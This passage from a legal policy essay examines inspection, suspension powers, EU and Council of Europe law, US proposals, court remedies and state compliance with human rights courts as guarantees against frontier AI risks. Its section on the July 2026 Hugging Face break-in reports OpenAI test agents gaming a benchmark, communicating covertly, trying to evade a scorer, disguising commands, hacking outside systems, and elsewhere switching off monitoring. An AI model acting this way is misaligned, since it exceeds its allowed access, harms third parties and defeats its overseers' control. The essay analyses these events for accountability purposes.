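Inspectors can measure plutonium years after a state makes it. With AI, they would have to monitor the chips during training, because afterwards they could never be sure they had found every copy of the model.

The two inspectorates also differ in whom they inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections voluntarily. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would therefore exempt the two countries that matter most. The chemical convention is the better precedent because it applies the same rules to every member. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that threatens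 national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Congress would probably want similar protection against inspectors who asked to take away a copy of a model.

### The power to stop

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a two-week suspension would delay the company and leave its chips idle without destroying the work already done. A regulator could therefore order a short suspension on evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban. A national regulator is the natural body to do this because it can send police to the data centre and order the power company to disconnect it. It would act on an inspector's report, a failed test or an unexplained gap in the chip balance, and the company could challenge the decision during the suspension.

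The power to halt a run fails when the regulator learns of the run too late, when someone has already copied the weights, or when the regulator's own government wants the run to continue. An international body could help with the last problem, but neither arms inspectorate can halt anything. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA access to two sites where inspectors suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. The agency could only report this to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

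That was more than a decade after the inspectors raised the alarm, and AI may leave much less time. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period before a much more capable model can help develop later ones, and VandeHei and Allen say it would last 60 to 90 days. A regulator would at least know how long it had to examine the model before the company used it to develop others.

### What European law already provides

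On paper, the EU's AI Act has three of the four parts. It sets a threshold above which developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not require a licence, so a company that has told the Commission about its model need not wait for approval.

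In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Italian constitutional lawyer Patroni Griffi (2026) calls the AI Act applied constitutionalism because it limits private power in order to protect rights, but regards global governance of AI as still largely utopian. The Act carries out part of Ferrajoli's proposal to extend constitutional limits to private companies. However, it is not rigid, because ordinary EU legislation could weaken it.

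There is disagreement over whether the Act covers models still in testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run to its retirement. But the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around the point of sale, and sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply earlier. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the legislators had planned trials in mind, not a model's escape.

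The Commission's reading works fairly well for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because its developer must then answer for how it managed the risks from the start. It works badly for a model that a company trains in California and uses only internally, because such a model could cause a catastrophe without ever being put on any market.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the first real test. The Commission's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could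 open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, so a formal investigation would open at least four months later. That delay is longer than the waiting period Amodei proposes. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. A penalty for the old model may then do little about the new one. The Commission is also short of inspectors. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had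 36 staff just before the new powers took effect.

The fines are large by ordinary standards. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. A developer that expected to win the whole market by training first might accept that, but losing access to European customers would be harder to accept. Neither fines nor loss of market access would let the Commission enter an American data centre and stop a training run.

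### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. The United States signed it that year, but a signature alone does not bind a country to its rules. China took no part in the negotiations.

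The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures, so it need not apply those obligations directly to frontier developers. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. A government could use either exclusion to shield a military AI project, and perhaps a private one it considers strategically important.

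The convention's research exemption is better drafted than the AI Act's. It covers systems that are not yet available for use, but ends if testing has the potential to interfere with human rights. An agent that broke out of a test environment and disabled a hospital would plainly meet that condition. The convention also requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. However, it provides for no threshold, licence, international inspectors or court. Members report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

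The UN's two AI bodies cannot bind anyone. In 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and others, and limited both to non-military AI. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. If states came to accept the panel's findings as they accept the IPCC's on climate, regulators could cite them when setting thresholds. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for pacing, coordination and help for countries that lack expertise. Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks, but said the urgency required practical solutions.

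### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

American federal law offers even less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. The headline of Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a constitution, but it would not meet Kelsen's or Ferrajoli's requirements for one, because the companies agreed to police themselves and no court can enforce the agreement.

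Amodei's plan of November 2026 would go much further. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private testers would check for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei also proposes a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

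The plan therefore provides strong inspection and a real power to stop a run. It gives the agency a veto instead of requiring a licence, so a run would go ahead if the agency were too overworked to decide. Congress could repeal the plan like any other statute, and it would bind only companies within American jurisdiction. Amodei argues for compulsory rules because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, and the same reasoning applies to countries. He would deal with China mainly by restricting its access to chips, data centres and American models, with some coordination on safety.

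Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving later models. That this is shorter than 60 to 90 days supports Amodei's case for legislation, because if only one company waits three months, its rivals gain a three-month advantage.

The plan's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, so they would need enough votes to override the veto.

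David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it supervises, but Sacks means that start-ups cannot afford the rules as large companies can. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the costs are fixed, so a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb them, but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

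Sacks's arithmetic is sound if the rules cover small firms. A $10 million audit hardly matters to a company that spends $50 billion a year, but it would take half of a start-up's $20 million budget. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, however, and very few start-ups could afford to train one. Sacks has a stronger case against a fixed computing threshold, which would cover more small firms every year as computing got cheaper. Congress could meet his objection by raising the threshold or by regulating only the largest developers. But VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If those models become dangerous, exempting the firms that build them protects competition but weakens the guarantee.

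Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for a different reason. Writing about the September essay that preceded the plan, he accepts that regulation can change the industry's incentives. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader that helps set the pace could protect its lead. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so they agree more than Karpf's title suggests.

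Their disagreement makes it especially important that testers are independent. A private tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to pass their models, and an evaluator who spends years inside one company may come to share its view of the risks. Congress could reduce both problems by having the regulator assign the testers and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, and by moving evaluators between companies. Developers should also have no say in who inspects them. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used that right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

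## Secondary guarantees: what courts can do before and after a disaster

An inspector who finds a breach still needs somebody with the power to order a remedy. In Ferrajoli's theory, courts have that power, and their duty to annul, punish or repair breaches is the secondary guarantee. But courts usually act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control.

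Courts can therefore help mainly with breaches of preventive duties and with near misses. Just as police can charge a drunk driver who got home safely, a court could penalise a developer for training a model without a licence, or for letting agents escape from a test even though nobody died. But a legislature must enact the preventive duty first. Where it has not, lawyers must rely on older, vaguer rules about nuisance and unfair business practices, as California is doing in a suit against OpenAI.

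### What a court can order

Most of the available remedies are slow compared with a training run of 100 days.

| Tool | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | A state at the ICJ; a person or group at the European Court of Human Rights | A plausible claim and an urgent risk of irreparable harm | Hours to about six weeks |
| Injunction against threatened harm | A public lawyer such as an attorney general, or somebody with a stake of their own | For a temporary order, a good chance of winning and harm in the meantime; for a permanent one, a breach that is likely to happen or recur | Days if temporary, often years if permanent |
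| Annulment of an authorisation | Somebody the decision affects, sometimes an association | That the authority broke the law when it gave permission | One to five years |
| Penalties | A regulator or public prosecutor | A past breach, beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case | Years |
| Reparation | The victim | A breach, damage and a causal link between them | Years, sometimes decades |
| Advisory opinion | The UN General Assembly and some other UN bodies | A legal question within the body's competence | About two years |

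An interim measure freezes a situation until the court can decide the case. The ICJ held in *LaGrand* (2001) that its interim orders bind states, though this doesn't guarantee that states obey them. The court issued its order in that case within a day of being asked. It took 18 days when Ukraine sought an order against Russia in 2022, and about six weeks when Australia asked it to stop France's nuclear tests in 1973. Each of these periods is shorter than a long training run.

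When the danger is uncertain, judges tend to compromise. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. Twenty-four days later, the tribunal let the plant open because it saw no urgent danger in the short time before an arbitration panel could take over, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks. A court that had to decide whether to halt a training run would probably do something similar. Even an exchange of information would help a government that knew only that the run was under way.

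National courts can issue injunctions against harm that has not happened yet. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone might fail that test, although it amounts to eight million expected deaths. California's state courts are more flexible. They consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. But however severe the threat, the plaintiff must still show some chance of proving that the defendant broke a law.

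On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

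The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice it complains about, so the nonprofits may well have standing. They must then show that building a frontier model is an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A chief executive's frightening forecast does not prove that. Even a judge who accepted all their evidence might prefer a narrower order about testing and security to one that stopped five companies' research.

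Annulment works only where somebody has given permission. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), a local resident persuaded the UK Supreme Court to quash planning permission for an oil well because the council had considered the emissions from drilling but not from burning the oil. A regulator that licensed a training run without considering what users might do with the model could lose on similar grounds. But the ruling came nearly five years after the council granted permission in 2019. And the United States does not license training runs, so a court there would have no permission to annul.

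Penalties and reparation come too late for the worst cases. Under *Factory at Chorzów* (1928), reparation in international law must restore, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the breach. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. If so, a law requiring developers to be fully insured before training would amount to a ban.

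An advisory opinion requires neither a defendant nor a breach, but it is not binding. The closest precedent for a technology that could kill everyone is the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which took 19 months. The judges found that using such weapons would generally be unlawful. They declined to say whether that held for a state whose survival was at stake, a decision made by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split. A government that feared losing an AI race to a rival would also argue that its survival was at stake.

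### A tribunal that does not punish

Some harms are too diffuse for most of these tools. Criminal law punishes an act only if a statute defined it in advance, it caused the harm, and the accused personally committed it. Ferrajoli thinks that mass deaths from hunger or global warming meet none of these conditions. They result from countless political and economic decisions, and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular person. He would keep the conditions because they protect innocent people from prosecutors, but he objects that people have come to treat whatever the criminal law does not punish as permitted, or even as a natural misfortune.

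He therefore calls such harms system crimes, and article 90 of his draft constitution creates a separate tribunal for them. In his 2024 essay, he suggests there could be several, such as one on the environment and another on deaths from firearms. They would be modelled on South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of apartheid. They would establish that a system crime had occurred and who bore political responsibility for it. The Spanish philosopher Villacañas (2024), in *Ferrajoli*, stresses that these would be official institutions with their own prosecutors and public funding, unlike the tribunals of opinion that activists set up.

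A ruling that a state is responsible can be useful even if it carries no punishment. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation, because it had not been shown that Serbian efforts would have prevented the killings, and treated its own declaration as the remedy. The judgment established that a state can be responsible for failing to try, even when trying might not have worked. That would be a valuable precedent in a case against a government that ignored warnings about AI. However, the case did not prevent the massacre, which took place in 1995, two years after Bosnia brought it to the court.

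South Africa's truth commission could grant amnesty for political crimes to people who told the whole truth, and more than 7,000 applied. Those who kept quiet risked prosecution. Ferrajoli's tribunal would deal with system crimes, which carry no threat of prosecution, so a minister or chief executive would have little reason to confess.

Most AI harms don't fit Ferrajoli's definition of a system crime, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each has executives who approve the large runs and engineers who keep records of them. Prosecutors sometimes succeed in holding the head of a company criminally liable. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a food warehouse that he had the authority to keep clean. Legislators could put a similar duty on the head of an AI company. In a civil suit, the Florida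 Attorney General's Office is already trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to Floridians. It filed the case on 1 June 2026 and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Calling a harm like this a system crime would make it easier for executives to avoid personal responsibility.

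The idea fits a race among developers better, because the total danger may not come from any one of them. Villacañas observes that Ferrajoli's book does not describe how the states, markets and criminal organisations behind system crimes work together. A tribunal on AI would have to describe how the developers' actions combine, including who set the pace and who could have slowed it. It would have to do this before the catastrophe, which makes it more like a public inquiry than a court.

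### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these guarantees because it was a near miss, the developer is known, and the records are unusually full. OpenAI let three outsiders from METR, an independent evaluator, and its partner Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. Most of what follows comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

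OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On 8 July one agent started a message board there by creating folders with messages in their names. About 1,200 agents found it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

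Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have produced the right answer without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, some after reasoning that the attack was outside their task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built the transcript check the agents were trying to get around.

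*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the episode a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

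A court would have trouble with some of the evidence. The agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and in about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, though only on a small scale. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their remit did not include earlier incidents during training, which would help a judge decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, or OpenAI's plan for preventing another, which would help decide whether an injunction is needed.

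### Who can sue, and for what

No duty in current American law fits the event well. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but an AI agent is not a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, as passed, requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that this provision does not apply.

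Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care, and claim the cost of cleaning up. The customers whose data the agents accessed might have claims too. None of these plaintiffs has much reason to ask for safer testing from now on, which is what the public needs, but an attorney general has reason to ask for it.

Few usable remedies exist above the national level. Anyone may petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about the United States, and the commission can request urgent precautionary measures, but the US government does not regard its decisions as binding. The European Commission's reported investigations concern duties under EU law.

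On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the old rule against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, with their safeguards deliberately removed or left out, and that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

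OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California Attorney General Bonta may also be able to rely on an earlier promise. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he said he had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

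The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control is a violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers about safety. If the court found that a million customers were misled and counted each one as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Californian courts have counted misleading communications before, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for the way it marketed surgical mesh. OpenAI therefore faces a greater financial risk from its statements about safety than from its agents' actions. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to avoid making safety promises, since a developer that made none would be safer in court.

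Court orders matter more than money for preventing a catastrophe. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, and surrender any profits from them. To get an injunction, he must show that the conduct is likely to recur. OpenAI can reply that it has already changed. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company said in August it was building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. Bonta can point to OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to switch off monitoring. He can also cite the broader finding in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

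OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. That defence is weaker than it sounds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios. The owners argued that hardly anyone in the trade supplied them, but the court held that a whole industry can be careless.

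A better argument for leniency is that punishment may discourage openness. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware while drafting their report that it might deter other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reports an escape within days, but not one that hides it. It would only partly protect OpenAI if the state is right that the company disclosed a third of its incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material.

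The suit has barely begun. A defendant in California has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December 2026. Bonta would have to file a separate motion to get a temporary injunction while the case proceeds, which could take years. Californian counties and cities sued the makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. The agents' attack lasted about two and a half days, and the state filed its suit 18 weeks later.

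Ferrajoli's draft needs the licensing article, 57 bis, to cover frontier AI. Without that article, the draft would change less than one might expect.

| | Present law | Ferrajoli's draft | The draft with article 57 bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty breached | To take reasonable care and not mislead customers | Not to use economic freedom to harm people's safety (article 40) | To train and hold dangerous models only with authorisation, and on its terms |
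| Who can act | Attorney general, Hugging Face, its customers | Much the same people | The inspecting committee and an international prosecutor as well |
| Where | San Francisco Superior Court | National courts; perhaps the tribunal for system crimes | The committee itself, then the international criminal court |
| Remedy | Court orders, penalties, damages | National remedies; perhaps a finding of political responsibility | Suspension of the model within days; punishment of individuals |

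The constitutional court could do little in either version, because no American statute had authorised the test. The tribunal for system crimes would be the wrong place to try OpenAI, whose part in the attack is well documented. It would be more useful for examining the whole series of escapes in 2026, since Anthropic, Meta and others reported incidents of their own. Even under article 57 bis, OpenAI might have held a valid licence. The case would then depend on whether the licence required the agents to be isolated and whether anybody was checking their isolation on 8 July, when the first message appeared on the board, three days before the attack.

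## How far states obey supranational rights bodies

A supranational court relies on the losing state to remedy the violation. By contrast, if California wins its case against OpenAI and the company ignores the order, the judge can fine it and jail executives for contempt. Human rights courts have the longest record of how often states comply, since the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg gave its first judgment in 1960.

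States mostly pay the compensation that regional human rights courts award. They change their laws slowly and rarely prosecute their own officials, and some withdraw from the court when a ruling threatens the people in power. None of these courts has jurisdiction over the United States or China.

### Four systems and their figures

European governments supervise one another's compliance with European Court of Human Rights judgments through the Committee of Ministers, on which all 46 members of the Council of Europe sit. The committee asks a losing state for a plan, questions its representatives and closes the case once it is satisfied. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026) contains the committee's figures for 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights supervises compliance with its own judgments, so its *Annual Report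 2024* (2025) has a heading for this work.

The African Court asks states to report to it but needs the African Union's Executive Council, a body of ministers, to put pressure on them. At the council's request, the court submitted a draft monitoring framework in February 2019. Seven years later a technical committee was still considering it, according to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026). The court's own figures come from its activity report to the council for 2025 (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2026).

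The UN treaty bodies are committees of experts, and their findings on individual complaints are not formally binding. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, calculated in *From Judgment to Justice* (2010) that states had responded satisfactorily to about 12% of the violations found by the Human Rights Committee, the best known of these bodies.

| | European Court | Inter-American Court | African Court | UN Human Rights Committee |
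|---|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | 46 | 20 | 34 | More than 170, of which about 115 accept individual complaints |
| Who may complain | Anyone affected; other states | States and the Inter-American Commission, which takes petitions from the public | States, the African Commission and African intergovernmental bodies; individuals and NGOs against only seven states | Individuals, where the state has agreed; some states |
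| Binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who supervises | Committee of Ministers | The court | The court and the African Union's Executive Council | The committee |
| Compliance | Council of Europe: 949 cases closed in 2025; 3,889 open, plus 3,025 against Russia | Roughly 300 judgments under supervision at the end of 2024 | African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights: of 104 cases with violations, 2 fully carried out, 10 partly, no information on 92 | Open Society Justice Initiative: about 12% satisfactory in 2010 |
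| Departures | Greece, 1969 (returned 1974); Russia, 2022 | Trinidad and Tobago, 1999; Venezuela, 2013 | Five states have withdrawn individual access | Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Belarus have left the complaints procedure |

These figures count different things, so ranking the four systems by them would be a mistake. Europe's 3,889 open cases include those in which a state is still working on a reform, and a case drops out of the total when the reform is finished. One case can also involve many people. In 2025, four judgments against Turkey concerned 2,557 applicants.

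The African court's figure of 2% full compliance is a minimum, because the court had no report on the outcome in 92 of the 104 cases. The figure also mostly reflects Tanzania, which lost 76 of them. But time alone has not improved the result. The legal scholar Ayeni cites an earlier count of 84 cases, in which states had also fully carried out two decisions, both by Burkina Faso.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights says states have fully complied with 8.3% of its 156 published reports on the merits of a case, partially complied with 62.8% and not yet complied with 28.2%. However, it generally publishes such a report only after the state has failed to act on a confidential version, so the figures leave out states that acted at that earlier stage.

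Courts that issue more orders per case also appear to achieve less when compliance is measured by whole cases. The African Court made 586 orders in its 104 cases, or between five and six per case. If a state has a 70% chance of carrying out each of six orders, and the chances are independent, it will carry out all six in only 12% of cases, even though it obeys most of the orders.

### Which orders states carry out

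Orders to pay compensation are the easiest to obey, because a finance ministry makes the payment, no official loses a job, and the sum is usually small. Most European states pay on time, according to the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, the Committee of Ministers was still waiting for proof of payment in 1,066 cases. Most of the delays are in Ukraine, where the war makes it hard to find and pay people, and Azerbaijan, which has stopped answering.

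The best comparison of how states comply with different kinds of order comes from Latin America. In *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection* (2010), Fernando Basch and colleagues tracked 462 measures that the Inter-American Commission and Court had recommended, approved or ordered between 2001 and 2006. States had fully carried out 36% of them and partly carried out 14%. They had complied with about 58% of the measures that required money, but only about 10% of those that required them to investigate and punish someone.

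A government can free a prisoner quickly, but doing so may amount to admitting that the prosecution was political. In September 1997 the Inter-American Court ordered Peru to release María Elena Loayza Tamayo, a university teacher convicted of terrorism, and she was free within about a month. Two years later the court told the same government to retry four Chileans whom military judges had convicted of treason. President Alberto Fujimori responded by trying to withdraw Peru from the court's jurisdiction. The court held that Peru could withdraw only by leaving the American Convention on Human Rights entirely, and Peru resumed cooperation after Fujimori lost power.

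Law reform takes much longer. The Committee of Ministers separately counts "leading" cases, which identify a problem in a country for the first time and often require new legislation, according to *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* by the European Implementation Network and Democracy Reporting International. The committee closed 194 of these in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, but 1,162 were still open, 526 of them for more than five years. At the 2025 pace, clearing them would take six years even if no new ones arrived.

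Bosnia still has not carried out a 2009 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against the clauses in its constitution that bar Jews and Roma, among others, from the presidency. Britain lost a case in 2005 over its blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018, after Britain had let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote. Switzerland has acted faster, strengthening its climate legislation since it lost the *KlimaSeniorinnen* case in 2024, but that case, like Bosnia's, remains open.

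States comply least with orders to prosecute. Prosecutions need the cooperation of police, prosecutors and judges, and the suspects are often powerful. Alexandra Huneeus found in *Courts Resisting Courts* (2011) that compliance with the Inter-American Court falls as more branches of the state have to act, and that it is especially poor when prosecutors and judges must. A government that wants to obey may still be unable to secure a conviction.

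Burkina Faso's two successes include both law reform and a criminal investigation. After the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled for a convicted editor in 2014, the country reported that it had removed prison sentences for defamation and cleared his record. In the other case, over the 1998 murder of the journalist Norbert Zongo and three companions, it paid the families and reopened the investigation. The Court counts the order to reopen the investigation as fully carried out, though it mentions the arrest of three soldiers and no conviction. Blaise Compaoré, president since 1987, fell from power in October 2014, and his successors complied with rulings that mostly embarrassed him.

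Interim measures are the closest thing to an order to halt a training run, and states have a mixed record of obeying them. On 14 June 2022 the European Court told Britain not to deport an asylum seeker to Rwanda, and the plane did not take off that night. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that let ministers decide whether to obey such orders in Rwanda cases. The African Court had granted interim measures in 48 rulings by the end of 2025. In all seven pending cases where such measures applied, it was still waiting for states to report what they had done.

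A rights court that dealt with frontier AI would therefore probably find compensation the easiest remedy to obtain, since a state could easily afford to pay it for an escaped agent, but compensation is also the remedy that matters least. An order to create a licensing system would require law reform, which often takes more than five years, and a state would need to act within weeks on an order to stop a training run.

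### Whether the courts change anything

High compliance can be weak evidence that a treaty works, because the states that join tend to be those already willing to comply. If Norway ratifies a treaty against torture and does not torture anyone, the treaty may have had no effect. To measure a treaty's effect, a researcher has to estimate what the state would have done without it.

Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby, in *Partial Compliance* (2010), examine how much of a judgment states carry out once they are in the system. They coded the Inter-American Court's compliance orders and found full compliance in about 6% of cases, partial compliance in about 83% and none in about 11%. They also compared the European system. The Inter-American Court lists the measures a state must take, which makes omissions easy to see, while the European Court has usually left the choice of remedy to the state and the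 Committee of Ministers. All the states in the study had already accepted a court's jurisdiction, so the sample overrepresents willing states, and the study does not correct for this. Its percentages therefore can't be used to predict how a state that has refused to join would behave.

Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten deal with the problem more directly in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014). They looked at European Court rulings on the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people, and at the laws of every Council of Europe member, including those that had not been sued. All these states had joined the same court, so joining cannot explain why some changed their laws after a ruling and others did not.

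European attitudes toward gay people were changing anyway, and the judges may have followed them. To measure this trend, Helfer and Voeten collected data on similar policies that no ruling had addressed. Even allowing for the trend, a judgment against one country made reform in others substantially more likely. The effect was especially large where the public was hostile to gay people, provided that national courts could use the ruling to strike down laws or that the government was not ideologically opposed.

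A ruling against one state can also change the law in others, so counting only what the losing state does understates a court's influence. This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it depends on a shared court and on national judges who will apply its rulings. A European judgment requiring Britain to regulate AI laboratories might well change the law in France, but it has no comparable way of changing American or Chinese law.

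Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached much gloomier conclusions about UN human rights treaties. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), they examined 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, using a five-point scale of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Ratification was not generally associated with better behavior, and was sometimes associated with worse. Countries with more links to international human rights groups did improve. In *Justice Lost!* (2007), they studied the most repressive governments and found that the treaties mostly had no effect, even many years after ratification.

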